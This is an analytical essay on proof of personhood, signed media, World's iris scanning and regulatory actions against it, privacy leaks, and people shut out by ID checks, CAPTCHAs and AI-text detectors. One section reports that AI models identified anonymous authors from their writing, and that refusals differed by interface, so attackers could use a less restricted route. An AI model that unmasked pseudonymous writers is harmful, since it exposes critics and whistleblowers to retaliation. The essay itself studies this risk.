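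The example of 1,000 photographs supports them on average. If nobody signs, a careful viewer gives each of the 900 genuine photographs a 10 per cent chance of being fake. If 95 per cent of the genuine photographs are signed and no fakes are, the 855 signed ones are free of doubt, but the viewer gives each of the other 45 a 69 per cent chance of being fake. The average doubt about a genuine photograph falls to about 3.4 per cent, but it now applies only to people who did not sign. Someone accused on the basis of an unsigned recording could then argue that an honest witness would have used a camera that signs, which doesn't work as an argument today because hardly anyone uses one.

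### Footage that nobody can sign

Some genuine footage will never carry a signature. WITNESS (2025), an organisation that supports people who use video to defend human rights, notes that everything recorded before the technology existed lacks one, and that some people cannot use or obtain the tools. Others could sign but would put themselves in danger, because a device identifier in the record could help a government find the person who filmed its police. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, also by WITNESS, examines this risk among others. The organisation worries that courts could dismiss evidence of abuses for lacking a cryptographic record, and that platforms could force people to choose between being visible and being safe.

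The formula doesn't justify dismissing such footage, because *s* has to describe the kind of footage in dispute. Suppose that 95 per cent of genuine photographs worldwide have a signature, but only 5 per cent of those from a region where people use old phones. If 10 per cent of the photographs from that region are fake, the chance that an unsigned one is fake is about 10 per cent, not the 69 per cent that the worldwide figure would give. A photograph from 1995 is an even clearer case, since no camera could have signed it. A denier will still quote the worldwide figure, and many viewers won't know the regional one.

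Young and colleagues also expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signing spreads. They suggest that checking tools might then have to tell users when they cannot establish where a file came from. Viewers and investigators assessing a witness's unsigned video of an atrocity would have to rely on other evidence, such as forensic analysis and what else they know about the event.

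## How much privacy do these schemes keep?

The best of these schemes let a person prove a fact about herself to a website without revealing who she is. But to get the proof, she may have had to let a company scan her iris or show a government her passport. The website also receives her network address along with the proof, and a forum receives whatever she writes.

Suppose Ines uses an anonymous proof of personhood to join the forum for people with depression. The table shows what others can still learn.

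| Layer | What the best schemes hide | What others can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Where Ines uses her credential | The issuer knows her identity or biometric data, and when she enrolled |
| Presentation | Her name and her visits to other sites | The forum knows who vouches for her and, if she has a pseudonym, when she returns |
| Network address | Nothing | The forum learns roughly where she is, and her internet provider learns that she visited it |
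| Cookies | Nothing | The forum recognises her browser, and advertisers may follow it between sites |
| Content | Nothing | Readers see what she writes about herself and how she writes |

### What arrives with the proof

In Porcelli's design, the token doesn't contain the user's IP address, but the site can still see that address from the internet connection that delivers the token. Only Tor hides it, by passing the connection through several computers so that the site sees the address of the last one.

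Cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, can also link visits that the tokens keep separate. After accepting a token, a site needs a way to recognise the browser until the session ends. If it keeps the cookie for a year, it can connect all of Ines's visits in that year, even though each of her tokens was different. If she registers with an email address, that would also connect her to other sites where she uses it.

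World acknowledged in 2023 that "privacy cannot be enforced outside of the Protocol", Citation Needed reported. World also warned that users who failed to keep their secret keys private could expose even their past actions.

### Regulators and World's iris codes

World's enrolment involves unusually sensitive data, and authorities in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America have acted against it.

| Place | Main objections | Latest reported step |
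|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Unnecessary and excessive collection | May 2024: order to stop scanning |
| Bavaria, for the EU | Inadequate erasure procedure and legal basis | December 2024: order for changes, which World said it would challenge in court |
| Philippines | Payment undermined consent | October 2025: order to stop, which World planned to appeal |
| Thailand | Consent | November 2025: order to suspend scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people |
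| Kenya | Payment undermined consent, no proper privacy assessment | January 2026: regulator confirmed deletion |
| Spain | Poor information, minors' data, no way to withdraw consent | February 2026: relaunch postponed after a warning |
| Colombia | Payment undermined consent, unclear purposes | June 2026: permanent closure, with no further appeal |

Much of World's legal trouble came from paying people to be scanned. Consent to a biometric scan is valid only if people are free to refuse, and regulators doubted that people were free to refuse when offered cryptocurrency. Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had obtained consent through inducement, and the Philippine privacy commission called the tokens "undue influence", according to Torpey. Nairobi Law Monthly (2026) reported that Kenya's data protection office had confirmed the deletion. Colombia's regulator also objected to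 the payments and found that World lacked adequate security for sensitive data, as Moss (2026) reports in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*.

Other objections concerned what World collected and how it handled the data. BCLP, a law firm, lists breaches of Hong Kong's rules on retention, transparency and people's right to see and correct their data. According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, the Philippine commission found no technical proof that the Orb deletes images within seconds. It also observed that someone who turns up to register has already shown that she is not a bot. That is true, but the iris scan is meant to check that she hasn't registered before. Thailand addressed its order to TIDC Worldverse, which represents Tools for Humanity there, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World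 iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024. Spain's National Court upheld the order, and in June World made a binding commitment to stay suspended, according to Letslaw, a Spanish law firm. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, led the EU's investigation because World has its European headquarters in Bavaria. In December 2024, it told World to provide an erasure procedure that complied with EU law and to get explicit consent for certain steps, and ordered it to delete some records collected without a sufficient legal basis (BayLDA, 2024).

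### Does splitting a code make it anonymous?

World replied that the Bavarian decision concerned a system it had already abandoned. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of its developer, Tools for Humanity, told Euronews (2024) that the company no longer collected iris codes and stored them in a database. Biometric Update describes the replacement, in which software splits each code into three pieces and World's systems keep no original. *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete Biometric Data Over GDPR Violations* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that World deleted its old iris data when it introduced the new system earlier in 2024.

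In January 2026, Tools for Humanity wrote to the AEPD that it planned to reopen in Spain. It said its latest system made data anonymous once it left the Orb, and that users now had direct control over their biometric data. It also proposed to reward Spanish users with subscriptions and other services instead of tokens, which would only partly answer the complaint about payments, since a free subscription is still an inducement.

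AEPD (2026) responded with a formal warning. The agency thought an iris code probably met the EU's legal definition of biometric data, because World uses it to confirm that a person is unique. It also doubted that users fully controlled the copy on their phones, since they apparently needed the company's app to access it. It could not find the legal basis for processing biometric data in World's published policies. PPC Land (2026) notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. World postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

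Colombia's regulator considered the split codes and held that encrypting or fragmenting biometric data is a legitimate safeguard, but that the data isn't anonymous if the system can still single out an individual.

The disagreement is mostly about what "anonymous" means. Splitting the codes reduces the risk from hackers, since no single organisation holds a readable copy. But the organisations can still work together to tell whether a particular eye has enrolled before, which World needs in order to refuse duplicates.

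The same requirement makes deletion difficult. If World erased the codes of 1.2 million Thais, it could not recognise them when they enrolled again.

The AEPD suggested that matching a person against her own record can be less intrusive than searching for her among everyone else's. World's selfie check matches the user against a picture stored on her phone. It can show that she is the person who enrolled, but not that she enrolled only once.

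### Why an iris cannot be replaced

If hackers steal a password, its owner can make it useless by choosing a new one. But a person has at most two irises, and their patterns are permanent, as Annett, Keagle and Giordano (2025) point out in *The Orb's Eye*.

World can give someone a new secret key, but her new account would still depend on the same eyes. If attackers reassembled her iris code from its pieces, they could compare it with iris scans taken anywhere else for the rest of her life. They might also learn more than her identity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has asked whether the codes reflect sex, ethnicity or medical conditions, according to Citation Needed. A stolen code would be less useful for impersonating her at an Orb, because the Orb checks for a live eye.

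World's handling of iris images has improved since 2023, when it encouraged people to let it keep their original images while it refined its software. Those who refused risked having to find an Orb and scan again.

### A recognisable writer

An unlinkable credential controls what Ines's phone sends to the forum, but not what she types. Desai and colleagues, who tested detectors of AI text, also asked AI models to name the human author of a single text without a list of candidates.

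Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it named the right one for 76 per cent of a sample of 2,000 reviews. Neither the reviews nor the names attached to them were ever public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A co-author of the study who had helped to run the conference carried out the tests himself, with ethics approval.

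The models also named the pseudonymous accounts that wrote some comments on Reddit, a discussion site. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31 per cent of recent comments, compared with 17 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the models had probably seen in training.

| Writer | Texts whose author Fable 5.2 named |
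|---|---|
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum in the past year | 69% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 | 13% |
| Reddit user with none | 2% |
| Fiction writer with over 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site | 100% |
| Fiction writer with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

Ines has published very little, so a current model would almost certainly fail to name her from one forum post. A well-known newspaper columnist who joined under a pseudonym would be at much greater risk. Even the columnist might be harder to recognise than these figures suggest, because most people in the tests were writing about their usual subjects. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79 per cent of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language, but only 13 per cent in one about anthropology.

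Someone trying to unmask critics could also ignore the model's weaker guesses. On the texts that had appeared in public, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right. If the results carried over to 1,000 anonymous complaints about a company, keeping only answers with that much confidence would identify the writers of about 218 and attribute about 32 to the wrong people.

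A lasting pseudonym may increase the risk because it links one person's posts. The models were generally better at identifying the authors of longer texts. Fable 5.2 named the authors of 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Tokens without a pseudonym don't link a writer's posts, unless the forum puts them under one account.

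Asking an AI model to disguise a writer's style only partly protects their anonymity. Rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying who wrote Reddit comments from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent. But for 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, it still named the author of 27.5 on average, compared with 32 before. Detectors also flag most human texts that a machine has reworded, so readers might dismiss a whistleblower's disguised account as AI-generated.

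Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Developers could make their models refuse such requests, but the same model behaved differently depending on how the researchers reached it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the ordinary developer interface. An attacker could also switch to a model with fewer restrictions. The only freely downloadable model in this test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named 5 per cent of the conference reviewers, so for now that option is much weaker.

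### What a certificate reveals about a photographer

A C2PA signature normally comes with an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to prove their identity. The certificate identifies its holder, the authority that issued it and the matching public key. A news agency wants to be named, but someone filming police violence may not. Even a certificate without her name can expose her if it appears on every picture she takes, because a government that found her camera could then attribute all of them to her.

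Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes work on protecting signers from retaliation, coercion and tracking, with methods that range from pseudonyms to stronger anonymity. A pseudonymous certificate lets viewers see that the same unnamed person signed a series of pictures, so she can build a reputation for reliable work. But if somebody identifies her from one picture, for example by recognising the view from her window, the rest of the series loses its anonymity too.

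The Pixel 10 signs each photograph with a new key so that photographs can't be linked by their keys, but then viewers can't recognise a photographer they trust. In a fully anonymous scheme, the signature would show only that the signer held an accepted certificate, not which one. Microsoft's researchers have released a prototype of their most private techniques.

Anonymity also makes forgeries harder to deal with. If nobody can tell which camera signed a false picture, the maker can't revoke that camera's certificate alone and may have to revoke them all, as Nikon did with the Z6III. Anonymous signing systems would need a way to exclude one compromised device without identifying its owner.

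### Real names in South Korea and China

Some governments have instead required people to identify themselves. In July 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on them. Sites typically checked the person's name against her resident registration number, a 13-digit number that every citizen has. The law was meant to reduce abuse by making posters traceable.

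The law had little visible effect on malicious comments, which fell from 13.9 per cent of posts in 2007 to about 13 per cent a year later, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator at the time. A comparison of two years can't separate the law's effect from other changes.

The law also encouraged sites to hold data that criminals wanted. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The law was not solely to blame, because websites had collected identity numbers before it existed. Like an iris, a resident registration number was almost impossible to change at the time.

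On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges found that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign sites. They concluded that the benefit did not justify the restriction on free speech.

China also requires platforms to verify their users' real identities, and in July 2025 it brought in rules for a national network identity service. A person who chooses to enrol through the police ministry's app receives a code that she can give to platforms instead of her name and identity number. The code limits what a hacker could steal from a platform, but the state can match it to her name. Neither the issuer nor the state could match one of Porcelli's blind-signed tokens to a person's name.

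### Would services otherwise demand full identity?

Supporters of anonymous credentials argue that rejecting these credentials won't preserve today's anonymity, because services that need proof will ask for passports and face photographs instead. Some already do. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer support contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. Stealing Porcelli's spent tokens would give a thief only random numbers.

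New laws are also increasing demand for proof, whether or not anonymous credentials are available. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) lists a Turkish regulation that requires social networks to verify users' ages and bar children under 15. An anonymous proof of age would clearly be better for this than a copy of a passport.

The argument is weaker where the government wants to trace people, because such a government would have no reason to accept an unlinkable credential. South Korea's law, for example, was meant to help the authorities find abusive posters, and an unlinkable credential would have defeated that purpose.

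Companies may also add an anonymous proof to the data they already hold. Tinder users with a World badge still have dating profiles, and Zoom's business customers still have work accounts. Anonymous proofs might make checks more common. Many newspapers now let people read without proving anything, and one that would never ask for a passport could easily ask for a token.

Privacy law will not necessarily favour companies that offer alternatives to uploading documents, either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that Yoti stopped offering the app to new Spanish users after Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the company €950,000 over biometric data. An appeal could restore the app. A provider that mishandles biometric data can harm people even if the websites they visit learn very little about them.

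Anonymous credentials are most likely to replace identity documents where a service needs only one fact, such as a user's age, and the law requires the service to accept anonymous proof of it. Without such a law, a platform that profits from knowing its users could offer the anonymous option and still ask for a name.

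## Who is shut out when proof is required?

An anonymous credential protects only people who can get one and keep it working. Some people have no documents to show an issuer, or no phone that can run a wallet. Others have both but are shut out when a scanner fails to read their eyes, a thief takes the phone, or a clerk types the wrong date of birth.

| Obstacle | Proofs it blocks | Who often meets it |
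|---|---|---|
| No official documents | State wallets, passport checks | Migrants, homeless people, unregistered children |
| No recent smartphone | Wallets, World ID, photographs signed on a phone | Poorer and older people |
| A body the scanner can't read | Iris, fingerprint and face checks | People with worn fingertips, eye disease or facial paralysis |
| A lost or stolen phone | Anything whose secret key is on the phone | Anyone |
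| An issuer's mistake | Anything based on the issuer's record | Anyone, often without knowing |

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of age checks, adds foreign visitors to the groups that often lack the right documents. A refugee who moved to Ines's town last month may own a passport and a smartphone but not be listed in the registry, as she must be to comment on the river wall.

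### Documents and phones

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The number was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of these people are children whose births were never registered. Almost all adults in most regions have official proof, but only about 80 per cent do in sub-Saharan Africa, and nine countries there report less than 70 per cent. In Niger, the gap between men and women is 20 percentage points.

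A paper document may not be enough to prove identity online. The World Bank's *Global Dataset*, an older count, found at least 1.1 billion people with no digital record of their identity, compared with 850 million who had no official ID. In 2024, 2.9 billion people had no digital ID that worked for online transactions. In the surveyed countries that offer one, about 32 per cent of adults said they had it and 23 per cent had used it. Ownership ranged from 5 per cent in Bolivia to 81 per cent in Turkey. Many people have had no reason to enrol, so these figures don't show how many tried and failed. But a website that suddenly required the ID would turn away everyone without it, including 95 per cent of adults in Bolivia.

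Wallets also need a smartphone. In 2025, 86 per cent of the world's adults owned a mobile phone and 68 per cent owned a smartphone, according to the World Bank survey cited in Engineering News' *Mobile phones help to boost formal savings in low- and middle-income countries*. Nearly a third of adults therefore could not install a wallet, and the 68 per cent includes anyone whose smartphone is too old to run one.

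Websites that ask for a phone number instead of ID exclude fewer people, but those excluded often lack ID too. In a World Bank survey, about 41 per cent of adults without ID said they could not buy a SIM card.

### Scanners and clerks

Age and manual work can wear fingerprints smooth, and some eye conditions prevent an iris scan. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) warns that software that estimates age from a face may fail more often for people with facial paralysis or unusual features, and for people who can't hold a steady pose, but it doesn't measure how often.

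Clerical mistakes are harder to notice. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes how staff enrolling people in Aadhaar swap digits or misread handwritten documents. If a clerk records a woman born in 2001 as born in 2010, an age check in December 2026 will treat her as 16 instead of 25, and the website cannot detect the error.

The researchers propose software that estimates each applicant's age from a photograph and flags large differences from the stated age. The software also makes mistakes. In its worst error on one public collection, it estimated that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss was 45 when he was 95.

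### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence of what happens when a government requires proof of identity comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Families there buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. Some shopkeepers record sales that never took place and sell the grain elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage. To prevent this, the state began requiring a fingerprint check against the Aadhaar database at each purchase.

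Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied the change with the state's help in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). The government introduced the check in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, so the economists could compare places that had it with similar places that did not have it yet.

The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage. A fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain she took home, so a shopkeeper could still hand over 20 kilos and record 25. The average family received about as much as before and spent slightly more time and money getting it. Beneficiaries who had not registered an ID beforehand received 10 per cent less.

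Leakage fell later, when the government used the purchase records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left and cut deliveries to match. Many shops no longer had that grain, and customers bore part of the shortage, so benefits fell too. Over the whole series of reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues objected, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that summaries of the study implied experimental evidence of lower leakage "when it does nothing of the sort". They are right that the evidence for lower leakage is not experimental. Leakage fell after a change that affected all the areas, so the evidence is a comparison over time, which other events could have influenced. The evidence that unregistered people lost benefits is stronger because it comes from the random comparison.

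An earlier trial by the same economists had better results. *Building State Capacity* evaluated biometric cards for wage and pension payments in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. Payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt. The state had not finished the rollout, and people without a working card could still collect payments. The two trials differed in other ways, but Muralidharan and colleagues also blame most of the harm in Jharkhand on how the state managed the change.

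### From error rates to people

If a service with 50 million users wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, it shuts out 500,000 people. Measured failure rates can be higher. In 2018 the Aadhaar authority told India's Supreme Court that about 6 per cent of fingerprint checks and 8.5 per cent of iris checks failed nationally.

The number of people shut out depends on whether the same people keep failing. If each check rejects 6 per cent of 50 million people and failures are random, about 0.02 per cent (0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06), or 10,800 people, would still be rejected after three attempts. If the failures came entirely from people whose worn fingertips fail every time, all 3 million of them would still be rejected. The real figure is somewhere between, and the average failure rate per check is not enough to determine it.

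### CAPTCHAs and disabled users

Websites that don't require proof also shut people out. The 1,539 people who answered a survey of screen reader users, who rely on software that reads a page aloud, ranked CAPTCHAs as the web's most troublesome feature by a clear margin (WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*). They volunteered, so they may not represent all users. The 2026 survey did not repeat the question, but 22.9 per cent of its respondents thought the web had become less accessible over the past year, up from 18.6 per cent (WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*).

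W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) explains why alternatives to visual CAPTCHAs still shut people out. Blind people can't read distorted letters, deaf people can't use the audio version, and people who are both deaf and blind can use neither. Arithmetic puzzles stop people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, and many CAPTCHAs require users to read English.

*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) tested 50 people, 20 of them visually impaired, on Google's reCAPTCHA. Sighted participants got 82.5 per cent of their attempts right, while visually impaired participants got 70.6 per cent right with glasses and 48.4 per cent without. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 63 people. Participants solved Google's audio CAPTCHA on the first attempt only 23 per cent of the time, but solved one from a rival, Geetest, every time. Both studies were small,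 and both research teams were promoting CAPTCHAs of their own, which gave them a reason to choose tests that made Google's look bad.

Proof of personhood could help people who struggle with CAPTCHAs. A browser can send a token without requiring the user to see, hear or solve anything, and the W3C note welcomes such methods for that reason. But if a site replaces its CAPTCHA with a token, a blind woman with a national ID and a smartphone gains access, while a homeless man with good eyesight and no papers loses it. Both can get in if the site accepts either a CAPTCHA or a token.

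### Writers whom detectors wrongly accuse

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces a 2023 finding that seven popular detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of English test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a lecturer named Hahn, who noticed that Turnitin's software kept flagging his international students. One of them immediately showed him drafts and highlighted readings, and he concluded that the software was wrong.

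The best current detectors seem to have overcome this bias. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032 per cent on non-native English in its own test. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found no systematic bias in three families of detectors for Czech.

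Many free AI detectors are still unusable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so a university that chose the wrong tool would accuse nearly all such writers of using AI. The study included no native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't measure bias against non-native speakers.

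Non-native writers also have more reason to let AI correct their English. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model polish published abstracts. Pangram, in an earlier version than the one Desai and colleagues tested, flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the polished abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. These flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, but whether a student deserves punishment for that depends on the school's rules, which a detector's score does not reflect.

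Banning detectors would not end false accusations, because people also guess. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays by eye. The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, but GPTZero did not classify about a third of those essays as AI-written. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. In Chambers and Kelley's own test, a detector from 2019 flagged a slightly higher share of posts from autism forums on Reddit (1.9 per cent) than from general ones (1.5 per cent).

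The table scales some of these rates to 50 million. Its rows count different things, so they show the size of each problem but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Barrier | Measured rate | Out of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| No smartphone | 32% of adults worldwide | 16 million adults |
| Aadhaar fingerprint check | 6% of checks fail | 3 million checks |
| Google's audio CAPTCHA | 77% of first attempts fail | 38 million first attempts |
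| Turnitin on non-native English, in Pangram's comparison | 1.4% of human texts flagged | 700,000 texts |
| Pangram on non-native English | 0.032% of human texts flagged | 16,000 texts |

### Ways back in

Accepting credentials from several issuers helps most when people who can't get one from the first issuer can get one from another. Suppose 3 per cent of users can't get a credential from the state, and 3 per cent, independently, can't get one from a bank. A service with 50 million users would shut out nearly 3 million people if it required both credentials, but only 45,000 if it accepted either. In practice the problems overlap, because someone without papers usually has no bank account either. Each extra issuer also lets the landowner post one more comment per helper.

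Enrolment in person helps people who have papers but no digital record. It needs staff and offices near them, and rural residents are already less likely to have ID. Vouching can reach people who have no papers, such as a homeless man whose caseworker has known him for years, but not newcomers whom nobody knows. Capping how many people each person can vouch for would contain fraud. If a caseworker could vouch for at most 20 people, the landowner would need 250 corrupt caseworkers to create 5,000 false residents.

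A credential that carries a name is easy to replace when a phone is lost, because the issuer cancels the old one and signs another. Site-specific pseudonyms are harder to replace. If Ines's codes come from a secret on her phone, a new phone with a new secret gives her a new code on every site, and she loses her accounts. A banned user could also report his phone lost and come back under a new code. Restoring the old secret from a backup solves both problems, but a thief could steal the backup, or its owner could rent it out.

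Appeals take a lot of labour. If all 500,000 people in the 1 per cent example appealed and each case took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take about 70 full-time staff a year. Appeals also need evidence. A student can show drafts, but someone wrongly flagged as a duplicate by an iris system can hardly prove that she never enrolled. Appeals can also create new privacy risks, as the breach at Discord's contractor showed.

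The surest protection is to offer an alternative. The EU regulation behind the wallets makes them voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use one. Attackers will try the alternative too, so it should be slow or costly to use in bulk. Ines's council could accept comments on paper at the town hall, where staff would easily notice 5,000 forms from the landowner. A ration shop could give grain to a family whose fingerprint check fails and record the exception. Inspectors could then visit the shops that record far more exceptions than their neighbours.

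## Who controls the issuers and the lists of trusted keys?

Scanner faults and clerical mistakes shut people out by accident, but someone can also exclude a person deliberately by refusing to enrol them, cancelling their credential, or removing its issuer from a trust list. Different bodies hold these powers in each scheme.

| Scheme | Who enrols | Who can cancel | Who decides which keys count | Who sets the rules |
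|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | Operators of Orbs | Whoever runs the register of accounts | World, for Orbs | Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation |
| State wallet | The state's registry | The state | Governments, through published trust lists | Legislators and the European Commission |
| Device attestation | The maker, at the factory | The maker | Each site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf | Mostly the maker |
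| Content Credentials | A listed certificate authority, once a product has passed evaluation | The authority or the maker | C2PA, unless an app uses another list | C2PA's member companies |
| Callback | The phone company | The phone company | The person who calls | The phone company and its regulator |

In a callback, the father decides for himself which number is his daughter's, while users of the other schemes mostly rely on a list that someone else drew up.

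### One issuer or many

Each issuer that a site accepts gives every person one more identity there. The table applies this to the river wall consultation, assuming that each credential allows one comment and that the same people can enrol with every issuer. The last column also assumes that each issuer has an independent 2 per cent chance of being hacked, bribed or careless in a given year.

| Issuers accepted | Helpers needed for 5,000 comments | Can one issuer shut Ines out? | Chance that at least one issuer fails in a year |
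|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Yes | 2% |
| 5 | 1,000 | No | 10% |
| 10 | 500 | No | 18% |

A single failed issuer can let fake people in until the council stops accepting it. This is one drawback of letting people choose among issuers, as Adler and colleagues want.

The number of issuers matters less than whether they serve the same people. The 27 EU states mostly enrol their own residents, so a site that accepted all 27 identity records would still hold nearly everyone to one account. But someone refused by her own state generally could not turn to another. Issuers with overlapping populations would give people a choice, but would also let some of them get more than one account. The issuers could prevent this by comparing records, but they would need a common identifier for each person, which would recreate the central register that having several issuers is meant to avoid.

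### Yoti's share of age checks

Even where the law allows many providers, a few may end up with most of the business. By April 2026, 25 US states had passed laws requiring websites with sexual content to check visitors' ages. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) measured who does the checking. In August 2025, the researchers visited the home pages of a million popular websites through connections in Georgia and Texas, which had such laws, and New York, which did not. They searched the pages for traces of more than 60 age-check providers and compared the roughly 780,000 sites that loaded from all three states.

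| State | Sites with a provider | Sites using Yoti | Yoti's share | Share of the top five providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 1,650 | 991 | 60% | 72% |
| Texas | 1,602 | 994 | 62% | 74% |
| New York | 619 | 45 | 7% | 55% |

Much of Yoti's share comes from two customers. In Georgia, 701 of the 991 sites that use Yoti seem to belong to Hammy Media, a pornography company, and another 214 to Multi Media, LLC. Without those two operators, Yoti would be on 76 of the remaining 735 sites, or about 10 per cent. Yoti could therefore lose its lead if one large customer left, but visitors to the 701 sites cannot choose which provider the operator hires.

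The counts are minimums. The researchers checked 200 self-labelled adult sites by hand and found 48 with age checks, 16 of which their software had missed. Thirteen of the missed sites used Yoti, so Yoti's true share may be higher.

A dominant provider can also influence the law. When the Texas statute reached the US Supreme Court in 2025, Yoti filed a brief comparing online checks to a bartender's look at an ID. According to Minocha and colleagues, the justices relied on that brief, and one from the industry's trade association, for technical information. The majority upheld the law, reasoning partly that checking companies "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". The researchers then found that Yoti's checks also gathered details that could identify a visitor's browser. Engineers drafting an age-check architecture at the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, add that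 central intermediaries give attackers one large store of data to steal.

### World's company and foundation

World has presented itself as a decentralised project that will belong to everyone. In 2022 it created a nonprofit steward, now called the World Foundation. According to Fortune (2023), development stayed with Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company chaired by Altman and backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in venture funding.

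The Foundation, registered in the Cayman Islands, receives the proceeds of a $525 million token sale announced in July 2026, The Paypers reported. Members can make recommendations through a DAO, an organisation whose members vote online. The directors must carry these out "with best efforts", subject to their legal duties, Biometric Update reported in 2024. They can therefore decline a recommendation they think conflicts with those duties.

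The Foundation also pays the company. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* describes a transfer of 93.7 million tokens to Tools for Humanity for completing project milestones. A foundation can supervise a contractor it pays, but it has little leverage if nobody else could do the work.

World has gone furthest in decentralising the comparison of iris codes, which outside organisations now carry out. This protects the codes from any one operator, but whoever decides which Orbs are accepted still controls who can enrol. In 2023 the Orb was a proprietary device that cost thousands of dollars. Licensing more manufacturers would reduce that control, but it would also create more places where someone could build a rigged Orb.

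Annett and colleagues call Tools for Humanity's control a single global point of failure and warn that someone could use it to exclude chosen groups from online discussion. They propose that several parties govern the Orbs, overseen by national or intergovernmental bodies. Their concern about stored data is partly out of date because World now splits the codes, but the one about exclusion still applies.

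### Altman on both sides

Critics accuse Altman, who runs OpenAI and co-founded World, of selling a remedy for a problem that OpenAI helps to cause. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's tools are among those behind the bots and deepfakes that World offers protection from. Altman opened World's launch event in April 2026 by making the case for telling people from AI, according to Biometric Update.

World answers that the need exists no matter who supplies the AI. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity told Axios that "when anything can be fake, you don't know who and what to trust", though he was arguing for the product, not replying to the accusation. The World Foundation describes itself as independent.

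The company is right that closing OpenAI would not end the demand, because other firms' models can produce the same fakes. But Altman has a stake both in a company whose programs visit websites and in a system that tells websites which visitors are human. If World treated OpenAI's products more leniently than a rival's, outsiders might struggle to notice. Separating the ownership of the two companies would remove the incentive to favor OpenAI, whereas disclosure would only make people aware of it.

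OpenAI and World are also linked through research. Two of the three corresponding authors of Adler and colleagues' paper on personhood credentials listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and another lead author worked at a16z crypto, part of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed World. The paper does not argue for a particular design, and its example of an issuer is a state that gives a credential to everyone with a tax number, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was promoting World.

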